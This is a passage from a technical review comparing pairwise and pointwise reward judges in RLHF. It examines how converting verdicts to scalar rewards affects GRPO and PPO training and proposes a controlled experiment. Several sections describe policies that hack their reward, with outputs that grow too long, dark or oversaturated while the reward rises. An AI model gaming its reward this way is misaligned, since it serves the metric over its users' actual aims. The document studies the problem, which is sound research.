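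Cycles can't explain this gap, because the labels follow a fixed order of quality. Part of it may come from the design of the pointwise judge. Its scores differ by at most 1, so it can never predict more than a 73% chance that one crop is better, even when the difference is obvious. The training loss therefore keeps pushing the scores of clear pairs towards 0 and 1, where they respond less and less to the input. The judge can still rank crops correctly, but an unbounded score would have been a fairer baseline.

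For policy training, the team converts the verdicts into win rates among 16 videos, counting a win only if the judge's probability exceeds 0.85. Neither video wins a close pair, which avoids forcing a winner as the ranking method by Wang and colleagues does. All probabilities above the threshold still count the same, whether 0.86 or 0.99.

The 4-point lead is similar to the one Xu and colleagues found for their pairwise judge on in-domain data. But on difficult test pairs, Song and colleagues' pointwise judge was about as accurate as a pairwise judge trained on the same comparisons. A pairwise judge's advantage thus depends on the task and on how well the pointwise judge was designed.

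### An accuracy gap as an estimate of the loss

If pairwise judges are more accurate, some of that accuracy may be lost when training needs one number per answer. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues made an early attempt to measure this in *SLiC-HF* (2023). They trained two 11-billion-parameter judges on 64,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries. The ranking model reads two summaries and outputs "A" or "B". The reward model reads one summary and outputs "Good" or "Bad", and its probability of "Good" is the score.

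The ranking model matched 73.2% of held-out human verdicts and the reward model matched 71.3%. Zhao and colleagues propose this 1.9-point difference as an estimate of the noise that conversion adds.

The estimate is useful as a rough size, but it doesn't measure the effect of conversion, because it compares two judges trained on different tasks and never converts the ranking model's verdicts into scores. The reward model also learns to label the winner of each pair "Good" and the loser "Bad", as in the classifier that Sun and colleagues later studied, instead of using the Bradley–Terry loss. Zhao and colleagues note that both of their judges were about as accurate as the Bradley–Terry model by Stiennon and colleagues, which had only 6 billion parameters. Some of the gap may therefore come from how they trained the reward model. Accuracy also doesn't measure the gaps between rewards, so a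 conversion could keep every pair in the right order and still distort those gaps.

The two judges led to different policies. SLiC, the training method, makes the better of two summaries more likely than the worse one by a set margin, so it needs only a label for which is better. The policy trained on pairs from the ranking model produced summaries that beat the reference summaries 86.2% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the policy trained on pairs from the reward model. But the ranking model also picked the winners, which favours the policy it helped to train.

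Human raters compared both policies with Stiennon and colleagues' PPO model. They preferred the policy trained with the ranking model 66% of the time and the one trained with the reward model 56% of the time, but only the first result was statistically significant. Both policies wrote longer summaries than the PPO model and performed similarly to it when length was taken into account. These results are therefore weak evidence that a 2-point gap in accuracy leads to a clearly better policy.

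### A scalar copy of a pairwise judge

Xu and colleagues tried to turn a pairwise judge into a scalar one. They used the scalar version to train Pairwise-RL's alternative value model, which doesn't take the reference answer as input, but not to reward the policy.

The copy gives answer y the score s(y) and reference y* the score s(y*). It learns by minimising

$$\big(P(y \succ y^*) - [\,s(y) - s(y^*)\,]\big)^2$$

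As printed, this formula doesn't match the judge when the answer is exactly as good as the reference. The judge's probability is then 0.5, but the difference between two equal scores is 0. To match the judge, the copy would have to score references 0.5 lower than equally good samples. It can't do this reliably, because it scores each answer separately and the references come from the policy's own starting model.

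Xu and colleagues compared this value model with the one that reads the reference, using a small policy.

| Skill | Value model reads the reference | Value model learns from the scalar copy |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 39.5 | 36.8 |
| Mathematics | 36.4 | 34.0 |
| Coding | 18.9 | 15.8 |
| Knowledge | 58.6 | 55.7 |
| Language | 59.5 | 57.2 |
| Instruction following | 38.0 | 38.4 |

The version with the scalar copy did 2.3 to 3.1 points worse on five of the six skills. The team attributes this to the copying. The pairwise judge takes both answers as input together, but the copy has to score each one separately, so it is less accurate and the value model learns from the wrong targets.

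That explanation is plausible, but the second value model also lacks the reference as an input. Even if the copy of the judge were perfect, this value model would have less information about how hard the reference is to beat. A third version could separate the two effects by training a value model directly on the pairwise judge's rewards without showing it the reference. This is feasible because each prompt has one fixed reference and so a definite average reward. The cause would be the copy if this version matched the first, and the missing input if it matched the second.

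The experiment also doesn't show how a policy trained on converted rewards would perform. In both versions, the policy's reward came from the pairwise judge, and the scalar copy affected only the baseline. Errors in the reward can push the policy in the wrong direction, while those in the baseline mainly make updates noisier.

### Why written reasoning makes the probabilities extreme

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a judge's accuracy survives conversion to scalar rewards. They trained a scalar reward model and a pairwise judge from the same 3-billion-parameter language model on the same labels. The pairwise judge ranked answers much better on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but the policy trained with its probabilities as rewards reached only 31.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 30.5% for the policy trained with the scalar model. This result led them to base rewards on rankings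 instead of probabilities.

They blame the judge's written reasoning, which usually settles the verdict in advance. Call this reasoning z. The judge's overall probability that answer A wins is an average over everything it might write:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sum_z p(z)\; p(A \text{ wins} \mid z)$$

A single query samples one z and returns only the last factor, which is therefore close to 0 or 1. Training strengthens this effect because the judge learns from explanations that people wrote to justify the label, so it can nearly always predict the verdict from the explanation. Any remaining uncertainty is in which reasoning the judge generates, and the probability of the final word no longer reflects it.

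Suppose the judge's reasoning favors A in 70% of queries, and the judge assigns 99% probability to its verdict each time. A judge that answers without reasoning could report 0.7. With reasoning, the reward is 0.99 in 70% of queries and 0.01 in the rest. The average is still about 0.70, but the conversion adds a lot of noise. A single reward has a standard deviation of 0.45, and averaging eight queries reduces it to 0.16.

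GRPO can make this worse because it also magnifies tiny differences between probabilities near 1. These differences reflect how firmly the judge worded its conclusion at least as much as how good the answers are.

If extreme probabilities were the main problem, removing the reasoning should help. Wang and colleagues tried this with several judges and policies. The table shows AlpacaEval 2 win rates for policies that reason before they answer.

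| Policy and judge size | Scalar reward model | Judge's probability | Judge's probability, no written reasoning | Ranking within the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 3B judge | 30.5 | 31.4 | 32.4 | 36.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 8B judge | 33.2 | 35.8 | 35.1 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 3B judge | 27.8 | 30.9 | 28.4 | 33.2 |

Removing the reasoning helped in the first row but hurt in the other two. Reasoning may improve the verdicts about as much as it worsens the probabilities.

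The table also shows that the pairwise judge's lead doesn't always disappear. The judge's probability beat the scalar model by 0.9 points in the first row, but by 2.6 and 3.1 points in the others. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of roughly 1.6 points and none of these gaps is conclusive. The pairwise judge also had the advantage of learning from the annotators' written explanations as well as their labels. This could account for part of its better ranking, but not for why the benefit shrinks in policy training.

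Ranking the sampled answers with the same judge gave better policies in all three rows, so the judge had useful information that its probabilities did not capture. The reliance on a single reference answer may matter more than extreme probabilities, which are probably not the main reason for this loss. Averaging repeated queries should recover the judge's real uncertainty, yet averaging did even worse than a single query in the test that gave both methods the same number of queries.

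## Whether conversion makes policy training less stable

"Unstable" can mean several things, and a training run can have one of these problems without the others.

### What instability can mean

| Problem | What happens | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy updates | Different batches push the policy in different directions | Agreement between the gradients of two batches |
| Collapse | The policy's answers suddenly get much worse | Answer quality and KL divergence from the starting model during training |
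| Spread between runs | The same settings give different policies with different random seeds | Standard deviation of final quality over repeated runs |
| Late reward hacking | The reward keeps rising while quality falls | Reward and an independent measure of quality during training |

The gradient norm, which is the length of the update vector before the learning rate scales it, can be a misleading measure of how noisy updates are. GRPO rescales each group's rewards to a standard deviation of 1, so random rewards produce advantages as large as accurate ones do. The random parts of the gradient partly cancel when GRPO averages over the batch, so a noisier reward can lower the gradient norm.

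A better test is to freeze the policy, compute the gradient on two separate batches, and measure the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose each prompt's gradient consists of a shared part of length s and an independent random part of typical length n. With B prompts per batch, the cosine is roughly

$$\cos(g_1, g_2) \approx \frac{s^2}{s^2 + n^2/B}$$

If the random part is ten times as long as the shared part, the cosine is 0.5 for batches of 100 prompts and 0.8 for batches of 400. A conversion that adds noise to the reward lowers the cosine, so the developer needs larger batches to compensate.

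Reward hacking can occur even when the updates have little noise. If a judge consistently prefers longer answers, the updates largely agree and every seed produces a similar policy, but all the policies write answers that are too long. A run with noisy updates may still reach a good policy, though more slowly.

### From PaTaRM to Pairwise-RL

In a diagram by Jian and colleagues, a pairwise judge compares a new answer with a baseline answer, and the verdict is converted into a score using either its probability or a fixed rule. The diagram links approximation errors in this score to unstable training. Their claim therefore concerns rewards measured against a baseline answer, and it is not clear that they also mean win rates within a group. The diagram also attributes instability to pointwise judges, because their ratings are noisy.

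Pairwise-RL, by Xu and colleagues, has been cited to support the claim that conversion makes training less stable than pointwise methods, but it argues nearly the opposite. It attributes unstable training to the poorly calibrated scores of a model that scores each answer separately, and it proposes the kind of reward shown in the diagram as a remedy.

Since the two teams criticise different conversions, evidence against the Bradley–Terry fit doesn't count against converting a pairwise judge's verdicts.

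Pairwise-RL offers little direct evidence about stability. It attributes its gains on reasoning to reduced reward hacking. On internal reasoning tests, its 70-billion-parameter policy scored 51.1, compared with 48.7 for ordinary PPO. The paper also reports that the policy could move far from the starting model without hacking the reward, but it doesn't include the curves of reward and quality that readers would need to check this, or any repeated runs.

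In this paper, "stability" refers to how consistent the reference answers' win rates are from prompt to prompt. The team measured the variation in these win rates for each way of choosing references, and policies tended to be worse when the variation was larger. This suggests that uneven references can harm training, which lends some support to a narrower version of the claim by Jian and colleagues. It doesn't show that such training collapses or varies between seeds.

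Xu and colleagues' argument that bounded rewards keep updates small doesn't apply to GRPO, which Jian and colleagues used to train their policies. Xu and colleagues' limit on the size of updates depends on the mean squared advantage, and GRPO's normalisation makes this exactly 1 in every group unless all the rewards are equal. The limit is therefore the same for bounded and unbounded rewards.

They don't test the claim on a policy in their appendices either. In one, they add label noise to the training of a pairwise judge, and in the other, they track how the pointwise judge's scores drift during its own training. That drift would matter if the judge kept learning during policy training, but a judge that is fixed by then applies the same standard throughout.

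Jian and colleagues also tested their finished judge in both formats, over four runs with different random seeds. They had trained it only to score single answers, but it could also compare two when prompted.

| Judge and test | One answer at a time | Both answers together |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, RewardBench | 84.3 ± 0.3% | 87.0 ± 0.2% |
| 8B, RM-Bench | 78.7 ± 0.3% | 81.9 ± 0.2% |
| 14B, RewardBench | 87.2 ± 0.4% | 89.7 ± 0.5% |
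| 14B, RM-Bench | 80.3 ± 0.4% | 82.8 ± 0.2% |

The judge was 2.5 to 3.2 points more accurate when it compared answers than when it scored them, and its results varied by a similarly small amount in both formats. The team could therefore have tested its claim without training another judge, by training one policy on this judge's scores and another on its pairwise verdicts.

Jian and colleagues describe the gains from PaTaRM as more stable than those from training on examples or with DPO, but by "stable" they mean consistent across models, which does not rule out erratic training runs. On IFEval, PaTaRM improved four policies by 1.9 to 9.1 points, while the scalar reward model Skywork changed their scores by −0.1 to 6.6 points.

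### Policies trained with IRPM and with pairwise judges

The most direct evidence for the claim comes from Song and colleagues, who trained policies with both pairwise and pointwise judges. Every run started from Qwen2.5-7B and used the same training questions; only the judge changed. Two of the judges were pairwise (RRM and RM-R1), one was pointwise (their own IRPM), and the fourth was Skywork. They then tested the policies on subsets of MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with known correct answers, so the test did not depend on any of the four judges.

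Before training, the model answered 47.9% of the questions correctly. With one IRPM score per answer, it reached 54.0%, more than with RRM or Skywork. With four scores per answer, it reached 56.6%, and the team claims a lead over RM-R1 only for this version.

Benchmark results don't support one possible explanation, that IRPM was simply the better judge. PPE Correctness, in the table below, tests whether a judge can recognise correct answers, including answers to MMLU-Pro questions.

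| Judge, all with 32B parameters | Training examples | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM | 420,000 | 85.4% | 76.0% | 75.3% |
| RM-R1 | 73,000 | 83.9% | 78.4% | 75.6% |
| IRPM, one score | 21,000 | 79.6% | 74.6% | 70.0% |
| IRPM, average of two scores | 21,000 | 84.0% | 75.1% | 74.5% |
| IRPM, average of eight scores | 21,000 | 84.8% | 77.7% | 77.3% |

RRM was 5.3 points more accurate than a single IRPM score on PPE Correctness, but it produced a worse policy than the IRPM scores did. That would fit with conversion wasting some of RRM's accuracy, but the pairwise format alone can't explain the result. RM-R1, also a pairwise judge, was about as accurate as RRM, and its policy apparently did at least as well as the one trained with single IRPM scores. The judges also differ in training data and training method.

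RRM's conversion is a plausible source of error. To save calls, it compares each of the eight sampled answers with only four competitors. Suppose these are drawn at random from the other seven answers and the reward is the number of wins. Even with a perfect judge, the fourth-best answer wins 2.3 comparisons on average, with a standard deviation of 0.7 due entirely to which competitors are drawn. The fifth-best wins 1.7 on average, so the gap between the two answers is smaller than that standard deviation. Comparing all pairs would remove this noise, so the problem is the sampling of competitors rather than pairwise judging itself.

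Song and colleagues say the version with four scores has the same computational budget as the pairwise judges. Both use 32 judge calls for eight answers, since each answer gets either four scores or four competitors, but they may take different amounts of time. In a separate measurement, judging took 560 seconds per training step with RM-R1 and 210 seconds with IRPM. If the time grew in proportion to the number of scores, four scores per answer would take 840 seconds.

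These results measure the quality of the final policy, not the stability of its training. Final accuracy alone doesn't show whether a policy scored low because training collapsed, because it learned slowly, or because the judge rewarded the wrong things. The results show that a policy can still learn substantially from a pointwise judge. With the larger Qwen2.5-14B, IRPM raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 53.3% to 65.0%, close to the 66.6% of a model trained with access to the correct answers.

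The same paper contains a better-controlled test of stability, but the model it trains is the judge. A judge trained with GRPO is itself a policy, and its reward also comes from comparisons. The paper tests five ways to turn a labelled comparison into a reward for each scoring run, using the same data and starting model for all five.

| Reward for a run that scores the preferred answer | What happened in training |
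|---|---|
| Average predicted probability of beating the other answer's scores | The variance of the scores kept growing until training collapsed |
| Share of the other answer's scores that it exceeds | No collapse, but the second-highest variance |
| Whether it exceeds the other answer's average score | Among the lowest variance, best accuracy overall |
| Whether it exceeds the other answer's median score | Among the lowest variance |
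| Whether it exceeds an upper confidence limit for the other answer's scores | No collapse, but few runs earned a reward |

The form of a conversion can determine whether reinforcement learning collapses. But all five rewards in the test are conversions, and four worked, so the test gives no reason to avoid conversion altogether. The collapse came from the judge widening the gaps between its own scores, whereas a policy trained against a fixed judge can't change the scale of that judge's scores.

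### Pref-GRPO: the same scores as win rates

The most direct evidence against the claim that conversion makes policy training less stable comes from image generation. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev with GRPO on 5,000 prompts, sampling eight images for each. It compared pointwise scores with win rates from a pairwise judge, and the pointwise scores led to reward hacking.

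With UnifiedReward, a model that scores one image at a time, the reward rose throughout training while the images became unnaturally dark. With another scoring model, HPSv2, the colours became far too saturated, and image quality collapsed around step 160 while the reward was still rising. Using win rates from the pairwise judge as the reward caused neither problem.

The team attributes reward hacking to what it calls an illusory advantage. Images for the same prompt often get nearly equal scores, and GRPO magnifies the small gaps when it divides by the scores' standard deviation. All eight images start from the same random noise and so tend to look alike, which makes close scores more likely. As evidence, the team notes that HPSv2 gives more tightly clustered scores than UnifiedReward and that hacking began sooner with HPSv2. However, this compares only two scoring models, which also differ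 in other ways.

This explanation is incomplete, because GRPO also normalises win rates. If the scores are evenly spaced, win rates give the same advantages as the scores, however small the gaps between scores are.

Win rates change the advantages when the scores are unevenly spaced. Suppose seven images score 3.100, 3.101 and so on up to 3.106, and the best image scores 3.200. The best image gets an advantage of 2.64, and the other seven get negative ones. With win rates, the best image gets only 1.53, and the next three also get positive advantages. If the scoring model greatly overrates an occasional dark image, win rates limit how strongly that image affects the update. That limit may explain the improvement better than the average size of the gaps.

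The pairwise judge is a different model from UnifiedReward, so the main comparison changes both the judge and the form of the reward. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues ran a control in which they scored the images with UnifiedReward as before, but used each image's win rate, the share of the other images it outscored, as the reward.

| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
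|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 61.3 | 62.9 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.8 | 59.3 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward scores as win rates | 64.3 | 68.1 | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.5 | 70.5 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

UniGenBench and GenEval test whether an image matches its prompt. The other three columns are automatic estimates of image quality or appeal, and none of them served as a training reward.

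The control greatly reduced the drift towards dark images. Both runs used the same scoring model, and win rates keep the order of the scores within a group, so the model's mistakes about which image is better remained. The control changed the spacing of the rewards, and this was enough to make hacking less severe.

The control converts pointwise scores and involves no pairwise judging, so it shows that a conversion can make training more stable, but not that comparing two images does. It also doesn't show whether the spacing between scores matters only because of outliers. A third run could test this by clipping large advantages and leaving the other scores unchanged. The team rejects clipping because it only weakens the updates and leaves the policy optimizing for unreliable scores. But the same objection applies to the control. If a scoring model gives darker images higher scores, those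 images still rank first after conversion, so win rates may delay the drift without stopping it.

The control accounts for only 0.7 of the 5.8 points by which the pairwise judge beats UnifiedReward's scores on UniGenBench, and 0.9 of the 3.3 points on GenEval. Most of the improvement on both benchmarks came with the new judge.

The benchmarks also miss much of the hacking. The HPSv2 model produces oversaturated images that follow the prompts less well than the original model's, yet it scores higher on all three quality estimates. The UnifiedReward model improved on every measure in the table even though its images became darker. The evidence that the images darkened, and that they darkened less in the control, is therefore the images themselves. Ratings by people who didn't know which reward had produced each image would have been stronger evidence.

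Pairwise judging also took more computation. For groups of eight, it needed 112 judge calls per training step, compared with 32 for pointwise scores, and judging took 7 seconds instead of 3. The control avoids this because it calculates win rates from existing scores.

In a further test, the team reversed each of the pairwise judge's verdicts with a probability of 10%. The UniGenBench score fell from 69.5 to 67.9, still well above the 63.6 obtained with UnifiedReward's scores. The small drop is not very surprising, because if the original verdicts form a consistent ranking of eight images, the noisy win rates still correlate at about 0.92 with the original ones.

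Absolute scores didn't always cause problems. The team added a score from CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a text, to the pairwise win rates and saw no obvious reward hacking. The UniGenBench score rose slightly to 70.0, while the quality estimates fell a little.

The experiments by Fu and colleagues are a similar control for language models, since a sigmoid kept some PPO policies from collapsing. In both cases, converting existing scores again made training more stable. In the text experiments in *RankBuffer* and *Tournament-GRPO*, ranking also did better than pointwise scores, but mainly in the quality of the final policies.

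### An experiment that could settle the question

To settle whether conversion makes policy training less stable, an experiment would have to separate the effect of the judge's format from the effect of the reward's form. Developers could train a pointwise judge and a pairwise judge from the same base model on the same comparisons, then use each judge to produce two kinds of reward.

| Judge | Reward that keeps the size of differences | Reward that keeps only the order |
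|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | Average score | Win rate calculated from the average scores |
| Pairwise | Average probability of beating the other answers | Win rate calculated from the verdicts |

A fifth policy should learn from the pairwise judge's probability that an answer beats a fixed reference, because Jian and colleagues criticise this conversion. All five should start from the same model and use the same prompts and algorithm. GRPO would be a good choice because it puts all the rewards on a common scale, so one KL penalty suits them all. A second set of runs with PPO could show how much the results depend on the value model.

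The number of judge calls is easy to match for groups of eight answers. Comparing all pairs in both orders takes 56 calls, and so does scoring each answer seven times or comparing each answer with the reference seven times. But a pairwise judge reads two answers per call, so it would be fairer to match the total tokens each judge reads and writes. The developers should also report each judge's accuracy on held-out comparisons. Otherwise, readers may blame the conversion for a worse policy when the judge was less accurate.

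The number of runs needed depends on how much the results vary. If policies trained with different seeds differ by a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two averages of eight runs has a standard error of 1 point. Eight runs per reward, or 40 runs for all five rewards, could therefore detect a difference of somewhat more than 2 points. Detecting collapse also requires repeated runs. If a reward makes one run in five collapse, the chance of seeing no collapse is 80% with one run, 33% with five, and 17% with eight.

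Training should continue well after quality stops improving, because reward hacking can appear late. Jian and colleagues evaluated their mathematics policies at step 96 to save computation, while the collapse with HPSv2 in *Pref-GRPO* came around step 160, although the models and tasks are too different to compare these numbers directly. Developers should also try several learning rates, because the range that works may be narrow for one reward and include almost any setting for another.

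Researchers would regularly record the KL divergence from the starting model, how closely the gradients of two batches agree, the training reward, and an independent measure of quality. For questions with a known answer, that measure can be accuracy, as in Song and colleagues' tests, provided the judges never see the answer key. For open-ended writing, people should compare the policies' answers without knowing which reward each policy was trained on.

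If both pairwise rewards in the table led to more collapses or a wider spread between seeds than the pointwise rewards, the claim by Jian and colleagues would hold broadly. If only the reference-based reward did, the problem would be the use of a single reference, and developers could keep the pairwise judge and count wins instead. If the rewards that keep the size of differences were less stable for both judges, the spacing of the rewards would matter more than whether the judge reads one answer or two.
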